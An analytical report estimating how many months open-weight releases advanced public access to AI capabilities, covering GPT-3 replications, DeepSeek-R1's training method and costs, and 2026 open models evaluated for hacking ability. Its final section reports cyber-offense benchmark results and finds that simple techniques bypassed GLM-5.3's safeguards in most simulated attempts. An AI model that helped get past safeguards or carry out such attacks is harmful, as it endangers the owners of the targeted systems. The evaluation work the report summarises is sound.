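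In a study of this history for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it uses all its weights at once, learned to predict text, and took at least $10^{23}$ operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that. The definition doesn't require any test score, so a GPT-3-like model can be weaker than GPT-3. Cottier's standard for a successful replication is stricter, requiring the same design as the original and a score within 2% of it on the same tests.

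DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper but kept its weights private. The first successful replication, OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier estimated what the two projects needed, with 90% intervals for the costs:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
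| Computing cost including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final training run cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-3's, mainly because Meta used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Meta copied GPT-3's size and design, so it gained little from better training methods. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of training text, which Cottier estimates would have cut the computation by another factor of three.

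Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or a state. Cottier identified computing power as the main obstacle and skilled staff as the next, though more of one could partly make up for less of the other. With a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With about $10 million, four people with two years' experience of training large models might have managed it, because the larger budget allowed for more mistakes.

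Data and methods were smaller obstacles, partly because OpenAI had published so much about how it trained GPT-3. EleutherAI reused GPT-3's training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks. Publishing code and settings therefore probably helps small groups more than large ones.

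Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its related findings on how models improve with scale, another group would have discovered one or the other after six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but had not fully appreciated how useful such a large language model would be.

These six months do not measure how long the public would have waited for weights, because a lab that made the discovery would probably have kept its model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The figure does help estimate the delay when a developer withholds its method as well as its weights. Meta and BigScience were both responding to GPT-3, so if OpenAI had kept it secret, OPT-175B and BLOOM would probably have come out months later.

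### Whether a small group could have done it

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as the only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 and considers it a failure. Members of EleutherAI have replied that the group could have trained a full-size model but chose not to.

EleutherAI's own histories give the reply only partial support. They show that the group had the code and a promise of chips, but they blame the delays on hardware. A rough calculation suggests how much more hardware a full-size model would have needed. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so GPT-NeoX-20B, which saw 400 billion tokens, took

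$$6 \times (20\times10^{9}) \times (400\times10^{9}) \approx 4.8\times10^{22}$$

operations. GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$, or 6.5 times as many. The EleutherAI run lasted about eleven weeks, from early November 2021 to late January 2022. On the same chips, a copy of GPT-3 would have taken some 16 months and finished around March 2023, well after BLOOM. To finish sooner, the group would have needed CoreWeave to lend it several times as many chips.

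A smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3 with less computation. Cottier estimates from DeepMind's findings that such a model would need 15 billion weights and about 1.2 trillion tokens. Training it would have taken roughly twice the computation of GPT-NeoX-20B, or about five and a half months on EleutherAI's chips. But DeepMind published those findings only after EleutherAI had finished training, and EleutherAI's dataset held only about 300 billion tokens.

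A small group might have been able to reproduce GPT-3 if a sponsor had lent it more chips, or if it had known about DeepMind's findings earlier. Cottier's survey is good evidence of who had trained such models by 2022, but weaker evidence of who could have. By December 2022, Cottier thought a group like EleutherAI could probably do it.

EleutherAI stopped trying to train large models once other groups had published theirs. In a later history, EleutherAI says that by the end of 2022 the world no longer relied on it to train models that researchers could access, so it turned to studying them instead. If Meta and BigScience had kept their models private, EleutherAI might have continued. The public might then have waited less time for another model than the release dates imply, which would make the advance smaller. Continuing would have been difficult, though, because several of the group's leaders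 had left for other organisations in spring 2022.

EleutherAI defended its releases by arguing that they made little difference to dangerous actors. It listed large models that well-funded groups had already built and called it "futile" to try to keep the technology from bad actors. This argument is much stronger for states and large companies than for individuals. Cottier found no GPT-3-like model with widely accessible weights before OPT-175B, so an amateur could not have downloaded an equivalent of the models on EleutherAI's list.

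### The months gained from OPT-175B and LLaMA

The table shows the estimated advance from each release at two thresholds. It counts BLOOM and OPT-175B as similar to GPT-3, as Cottier's study did, and assumes the user has enough hardware to run any of the models. The first clearly better substitute for LLaMA was Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published on 25 May 2023.

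| Release | User | Similar to GPT-3 | Clearly better than GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 3 May 2022 | Approved researcher | 70 days, until BLOOM | None, because OPT-175B was not good enough |
| OPT-175B, 3 May 2022 | Anyone else | None, because they could not get it | None |
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | Approved researcher | None, because OPT-175B and BLOOM were already out | 90 days, until Falcon-40B |
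| LLaMA leak, 3 March 2023 | Anyone | None, because BLOOM was already out | 83 days, until Falcon-40B |

OPT-175B and LLaMA probably had little effect on when their substitutes, BLOOM and Falcon-40B, came out. BigScience started training BLOOM in March 2022, before Meta published OPT-175B, and the Abu Dhabi institute started training Falcon-40B in December 2022, before LLaMA came out. The gaps of 70 to 90 days between each release and its substitute are therefore reasonable estimates of how much sooner the release made the capability available, although LLaMA's popularity may have encouraged the institute to publish Falcon-40B.

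The weakest assumption is that OPT-175B and BLOOM were as good as GPT-3. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard, with an average accuracy on 14 tests about 2% lower than GPT-3's. Users complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Cottier later agreed that both models were very likely significantly weaker, and said that OPT-175B probably should not have counted as a successful replication.

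If neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM counts, OPT-175B's advance at the lower threshold falls from 70 days to zero, and the LLaMA leak's rises from zero to 83 days. The lag behind GPT-3 is 23 months if OPT-175B counts as both good enough and public, and about 25 months if BLOOM was the first public equivalent. If BLOOM was not good enough, the lag is 33 months, ending with the LLaMA leak.

Test scores alone are not enough to determine which threshold a model meets. GPT-3 got 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In October 2022 Google released a version of Flan-T5 with only 3 billion weights that got 52.4%. By that measure, anyone could download a better model than GPT-3 more than four months before the LLaMA leak. But Google had trained Flan-T5 on a large collection of question-and-answer tasks, and the model was a poor substitute for GPT-3 at open-ended writing. Scores also depend on the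 scoring method. EleutherAI found that comparing a model's probabilities for the full answers, instead of for the letters A to D, could raise its MMLU score by as much as increasing its size from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion.

LLaMA's advance is longer if the threshold is higher. Its largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, against 55.4% for Falcon-40B. The first substitute at LLaMA's level from another developer was probably Falcon-180B, released on 6 September 2023, which makes the advance about six months. Meta's own Llama 2 came out sooner, 137 days after the leak. It counts as a substitute if we assume Meta would have released LLaMA to researchers without a leak, but not if we assume Meta would never have released LLaMA.

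For people with little hardware, the leak mattered even at the lower threshold. BLOOM's 176 billion weights take up about 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which requires a server with several large chips. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, takes up 26 gigabytes and was small enough for a hobbyist to run. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

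### What has changed since

The lag between closed models and their open equivalents has shrunk far more than the advance from a single open release. It took at least 25 months before an equal of GPT-3 was available for anyone to download, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed its closed equivalent by 64 days. The advances from GPT-3-class releases were 70 to 90 days, not much longer than the average of 57 days between leading open models in 2026. Three groups had responded to GPT-3 at about the same time, so OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B came out within 93 days of each other. A release can have a short advance even when there are few developers, if their projects happen to finish at about the same time.

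The gaps between such clusters could be long. After BLOOM's release, people who could not get a developer's approval may have waited up to 234 days for another general model at least as good, until LLaMA leaked. At least six companies have published strong open models in 2026, so a gap that long is less likely while they keep publishing.

These companies also depend less on sponsors. EleutherAI and BigScience could train their models only because CoreWeave and the French state paid for the computing, so any delay by a sponsor held up the project. Today's open developers mostly buy or rent their own chips, and newcomers can start from published weights or distil a stronger model. In 2020, no published weights were close to GPT-3's level.

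Computing power still limits who can train a leading model, but sharing weights only with approved users is still an unreliable way to keep them from the public. LLaMA's weights were released this way and leaked a week later, so a developer that shares weights with many outsiders should plan for the public to get them too.

The years from 2020 to 2022 are also the closest real example of what happens if every leading lab withholds its weights. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that companies developed after GPT-3 and before OPT-175B, and none had widely accessible weights. The capability spread among large companies within about a year, but the public waited more than two years, until Meta and BigScience decided to publish their models. A rule against open releases would have prevented them from doing so.

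## Test case: DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The company also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and a paper on how it trained them all. It used the MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell the models, and it allowed distillation, which means training another model on R1's answers (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone who wanted a model like R1 could therefore run the weights, distil R1 into another model, or follow the method in the paper.

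### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, whose weights were already public. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first made R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error without worked examples.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each training question. The questions covered subjects such as maths, programming and logic, and a computer could check the answers. An answer earned a reward for being correct, and another for putting the working and the result in the right places. DeepSeek then compared each reward $r_i$ with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

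$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training algorithm, GRPO, then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the questions must be hard but not impossible.

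DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. Its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

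1. Staff and an AI model rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct answers in a clearer style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these examples.
2. The model went through reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 of the new model's correct answers and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
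4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and everyday requests. A computer can't check whether an essay is helpful, so other models scored those answers.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples and did not train them with reinforcement learning. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and have 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

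### What the reported costs leave out

DeepSeek published V3's costs in December 2024 and R1's only in a later version of the R1 paper. Both costs are based on a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 longer inputs and post-training | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
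| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3's cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. R1's figure likewise omits the trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model before training R1, and neither figure includes staff costs. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training can hardly include the cost of training that early R1 model.

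R1's training made up only 5% of the combined cost of the final runs for V3 and R1. Because V3-Base was already public, another lab could have skipped the other 95%. If training costs fall sixfold a year, someone with $1 million would have had to wait about a year to afford both models' final runs. They could have paid for R1's training three times over on the day the paper came out, though training a model takes more than paying for chips.

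### R1 and its rivals

The table compares R1 with models released shortly before and after it. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Model | Date | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Closed | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 27 November 2024 | Open | 50.0% | 54.5% | 41.9% |
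| OpenAI o1, API version | 17 December 2024 | Closed | 79.2% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Open | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| R1's 32-billion-weight distilled model | 20 January 2025 | Open | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 20 January 2025 | Closed | 77.5% | – | – |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 5 March 2025 | Open | 79.5% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 28 April 2025 | Open | 85.7% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

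The scores down to R1's distilled model come from DeepSeek's paper, which uses OpenAI's scores for o1 because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The remaining scores come from each model's developer, except QwQ-32B's science score, which Artificial Analysis measured. The versions of LiveCodeBench differ slightly, so small gaps in that column mean little.

R1 was about level with o1 in competition maths and programming. It was behind in science and much further behind on a test of obscure facts, where it scored 30.1% against o1's 47.0%. R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, against o1's 80%. That exam came out after R1's training, so its maths ability was not just memory of old questions.

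R1 had a large lead among open models. Data Phoenix's *Qwen with Questions (QwQ) is the latest LLM* called QwQ-32B-Preview the first reasoning model with a permissive licence. R1 came out 54 days after QwQ and beat it by nearly 30 points on AIME. For someone with a home computer, it is fairer to compare QwQ with R1's distilled model of the same size, which still scored almost 23 points higher than QwQ.

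Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. The two models had similar maths scores, but Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private, so it was no substitute for R1's open weights. Still, k1.5 showed that a second Chinese company had independently reached about the same level.

### Reproductions, with and without R1

Small groups soon reported training reasoning models for very little money. None of the results below reached R1's 79.8% on AIME.

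| Project | Date | What it trained | Reported cost or computation | Result | What it took from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1, Berkeley | 10 January 2025 | A 32-billion-weight Qwen model, on 17,000 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview | $450; 19 hours on 8 chips | 43.3% on AIME 2024 | Nothing |
| TinyZero, Berkeley | 24 January 2025 | A 3-billion-weight Qwen model, by reinforcement learning | Under $30 | Learned to search and check its work in a number puzzle | Method |
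| s1, Stanford and others | 31 January 2025 | A 32-billion-weight Qwen model, on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini | 26 minutes on 16 chips | 56.7% on AIME 2024 | Nothing |
| DeepScaleR, Berkeley | 10 February 2025 | R1's smallest distilled model, by more reinforcement learning | $4,500; 3,800 chip hours | 43.1% on AIME 2024, up from about 29% | Weights and method |
| DAPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua | 17 March 2025 | A 32-billion-weight Qwen model, by reinforcement learning | Half as many steps as DeepSeek's own test | 50% on AIME 2024 | Method |
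| Open-R1, Hugging Face | Began January 2025; model in May | A 7-billion-weight Qwen model, on R1's answers | No total published | About level with DeepSeek's distilled model of that size | Answers and method |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the difference between 43.3% and 56.7% is four questions. The costs cover the final training run but not the models these groups started from, which Alibaba had paid for.

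Sky-T1 and s1 are evidence that cheap distillation did not depend on R1. Sky-T1 came out ten days before R1 and used an open Alibaba model as its teacher. The teacher for s1 was Gemini, a closed model whose reasoning was visible at the time. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made o1 a poor teacher. R1 was a better teacher than Gemini, and switching from Gemini's answers to R1's improved most of s1's results.

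TinyZero and DAPO used the method without R1's weights or answers. TinyZero worked only on simple puzzles, so it confirmed that the method could produce self-checking in a small model but did not produce a rival to R1. DAPO is better evidence of how complete DeepSeek's paper was. The DAPO team's first attempt with DeepSeek's algorithm scored about 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. The team complained that the paper left out important details, and reached 50% only after making several changes of its own.

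Guo and colleagues also compared the two approaches on copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on R1's answers.

| Training of the 32-billion-weight model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

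For a group that could only afford a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek's method alone gave roughly the ability of QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could already download. Training on R1's answers instead gave a maths score 26 points higher. But a model of this size could improve on the 47% that DeepSeek's method reached without R1's answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released six weeks after R1, scored 79.5%. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card shows that it is the same size and also comes from the Qwen2.5 family. Alibaba credited reinforcement learning, but published too little to rule out that the model had also learned from a stronger one.

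The method also needs a suitable starting model. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later trial with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in maths, reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. V3-Base's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 existed, so that model could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web. The Qwen trial therefore suggests that the method works without such answers, at least on a small scale.

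### The months gained, with and without the paper

If DeepSeek had published the paper but withheld the weights of R1 and its distilled models, V3-Base would still have been public, and people who wanted R1's level in maths and programming would have waited 44 days for QwQ-32B. Compressed versions of QwQ-32B took up 17 to 35 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*), so some people with a good home computer could run it. R1 has about twenty times as many weights and needs a server.

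QwQ-32B was clearly weaker than R1 in science. Someone who also needed R1's ability in science would have had to wait until Alibaba published Qwen3-235B, 98 days after R1's release. Qwen3-235B scored 71.1% on GPQA Diamond, close enough to R1's 71.5% to count as equal.

Another lab might have reached the same capability sooner by training V3-Base with the published method. The final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took DeepSeek 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. A newcomer would first have had to work out what the paper left out, and the DAPO team published its solution 56 days after R1's release. Together, the two steps would take about 68 days. This estimate is rough because DAPO used a much smaller model. Nobody had much reason to attempt the full-size version once R1's weights were free.

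Withholding the paper as well would have slowed rivals only if they could not learn the same things elsewhere, and much of the method was already known. DeepSeek had published GRPO in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had revealed that o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's paper on Kimi k1.5 described a similar approach, in which the model learned from whether its final answers were right. DeepSeek's paper added that a model could start reinforcement learning without any worked examples. It also reported failed attempts to score each step of the working and to search through a tree of partial answers, which could have saved other labs months of work.

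If Moonshot AI's paper was just as useful to rivals, withholding DeepSeek's would have changed nothing. At the other extreme, if DeepSeek's paper let Alibaba work twice as fast from 20 January onwards, QwQ-32B would have taken 88 days without it and Qwen3-235B 196. Those figures are probably too high, since Alibaba already had a reasoning model in November and had little time to absorb a new method in the 44 days QwQ-32B actually took. But R1's success may also have made Alibaba hurry, and withholding only the weights could have weakened that effect too.

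| What DeepSeek withholds | Wait for R1's level in maths and programming | Wait for its level in science too |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 44 days | 68 to 98 days |
| Weights and paper | 44 to 88 days | 68 to 196 days |

The weights alone therefore advanced the capability anyone could obtain by about six weeks to three months, depending mostly on whether QwQ-32B counts as an adequate substitute. The weights and paper together advanced it by six weeks to six and a half months. The largest uncertainty in this second estimate is how much Alibaba learned from DeepSeek that it could not have learned from Moonshot AI or its own experiments.

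Without R1, the wait for an equally capable open model could have been longer than the 197 days between R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That model beat R1 in science and did not need DeepSeek's paper, but OpenAI might have published it later or not at all if R1 had not come out. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

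### Was R1 an expected step?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek had done nothing out of the ordinary. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, roughly as if its training budget had been halved. V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was only about five times less.

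Amodei ran a competitor and was using the essay to defend export controls on chips, so his judgement that V3 was weaker deserves some suspicion. A reply on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objected that the version of Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer one, which would make V3 less far behind than Amodei claimed. In DeepSeek's own tests, that newer version fixed 50.8% of software faults against V3's 42.0%, but V3 was far better at maths. Even if V3 was equal to Sonnet, a fivefold saving would be close to the fourfold saving that was normal for a year's progress. Later estimates that costs fall sixfold a year make V3's cost even less surprising.

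Amodei considered R1 less innovative than V3 and guessed that it was very cheap to make once V3 existed. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 supports this, as does the release of Kimi k1.5 and QwQ-32B by companies with strong models of their own. Amodei also expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly as training budgets grew. That has not happened so far, since several companies still publish strong open models.

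In a reply on LessWrong to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked why the essay passed over R1-Zero, quoting the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, which considered it "significantly more important than R1". If that is right, DeepSeek's most important contribution was a finding that any lab could have used just as soon without the weights. Falling costs help predict when another company could afford such a model, but not whether that company would publish it, so they cannot settle how long the public would otherwise have waited.

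### Whether R1 caught up with o1

The 130-day lag Raschka gives for R1 matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Treating R1 as equal to the o1 version that reached OpenAI's API in December gives a lag of only 34 days. OpenAI had this capability before its customers did. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, the unreleased o1 already solved 74% of AIME 2024 in September.

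Other tests suggest that R1 had not caught up. WeirdML measures how well models' code solves unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on this test but stayed behind the closed ones. DeepSeek's improved version of May 2025 still trailed o1, which no open model had matched 11 months after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind on their set of reasoning-era tests, a gap that the May version closed.

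R1 did better with human voters. On 24 January 2025, after a correction for writing style, it shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. R1 was strongest on short questions with checkable answers, which DeepSeek had trained it on, and weaker on long or unfamiliar coding work. The finding that it did not fully match o1 has held up well. Raschka's figure of 130 days is still reasonable for general ability, provided it isn't read as the time R1 took to match the finished o1.

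These disagreements barely affect the advance. By about August 2025, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML too.

### How much people used it

Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since DeepSeek sold access to R1 from the first day and other companies could host it. It is plausible, though, that R1 did little of the work that later earned AI companies most of their money. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering, where they had done little reinforcement learning because testing each answer took too long. Low use would make each month of earlier access less valuable but would not change how many months people gained.

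Much of R1's use was as a teacher or starting point for other models, which is the best support for the view that it changed who could build reasoning models. DeepScaleR improved one of R1's distilled models for $4,500, and Open-R1 provided training code and data that DeepSeek had not published. But small groups could build reasoning models without R1. Sky-T1 had already built one for $450, and nearly every project in the table relied on base models that Alibaba had given away. R1 gave these groups a much stronger teacher that they could run themselves, and Alibaba published another of about the same strength within 98 days.

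## Test case: open models with strong hacking ability, 2026

In April 2026, two closed models appeared that were much better at hacking than any before them. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ranks both models' gains among the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. Nobody could download either model, and it was unclear when an open model would match them.

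How far a model advances hacking ability depends on the kind of hacking. Finding a flaw in software is a different skill from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, and an intrusion through a whole network takes many such steps in a row. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* assessed finding and exploiting flaws separately. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, and well past GPT-5.5. The improvement in finding flaws was much less clear, because Glasswing's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them.

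### The official tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. Eighteen suited a technical person new to security, and the hardest eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, published on 16 June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier (Import AI, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

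AISI's other main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of the task because it was so long.

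AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the April jumps. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US testing centre CAISI, also places the model's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its general ability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was thus further behind in general ability than in hacking on CAISI's tests, whereas Epoch AI's averages for 2026 show open models further behind in hacking. The common view that open models trail most in hacking is therefore less certain than the separate estimates suggest.

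CAISI finished that assessment 22 days after the weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the model's weights came out.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component, with credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

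K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try ten times unnoticed would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders or alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

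Earlier evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The security firm Irregular later ran K3 on its own machines. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the ranking. K3 was the first open model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, while GLM-5.2 had solved none. No publicly evaluated model had solved any by the end of 2025, and closed models began solving them in early 2026.

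The early test did not delay the release. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights were released as promised, under a restrictive licence.

### Eleven days with GLM-5.3

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was a larger advance in hacking ability. It is GLM-5.2 with more post-training, which included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because of the model's capabilities.

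GLM-5.3 must have launched before 18 August, the date sometimes given, because ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) was out by the 17th. The Italian site noze checked Hugging Face on the 18th and found no weights. Its later article, *GLM-5.3*, says that Z.AI published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The weights therefore came eleven days after the launch.

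During that time, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while Z.AI tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. By the day of the announcement, Z.AI had already reported 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, found with the help of universities and Chinese security firms.

At the illustrative rates in the main example of Commey's model of release policy, a private period of eleven days gives defenders about a 7% chance of having protection in place before attackers find a substitute. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start of 140 days, from its announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which gives them about a 53% chance at the same rates. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber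 capabilities*, a 2026 study from Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues.

The table shows how the three open models compare.

| Model | Weights public (2026) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, shorter limit (tasks completed out of 869) | The Last Ones (average step out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 24% | 29 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 32% | 36 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 54% | 105 | – |
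| Best closed models, summer 2026 | – | 76% | 216 | 28.5 |

Z.AI supplied GLM-5.3's scores, and the two institutes supplied the other ExploitBench results and those for The Last Ones. Z.AI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, almost the same as the institutes' figure, so scores from the two sources are probably comparable on that test. The ExploitGym time limit is nominally two hours, but Z.AI adjusted it for each model's speed so that all could write about the same amount of text. Z.AI did not itself run the closed models on ExploitGym, so their lead there is less certain.

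### What outside testers found

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, which is consistent with Z.AI's ExploitBench scores.

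In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long, multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this contrast because it sells a rival product. The techniques worked on GLM-5.3 despite whatever Z.AI strengthened during the eleven days. This matters mainly for people with little skill, since capable attackers can remove the refusals anyway.

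An Epoch AI study published on 29 October found that GLM-5.3 could reverse-engineer published software patches into working attacks before the patches reached users' machines. Software maintainers can respond by getting patches to users faster, which restrictions on future models would not do.

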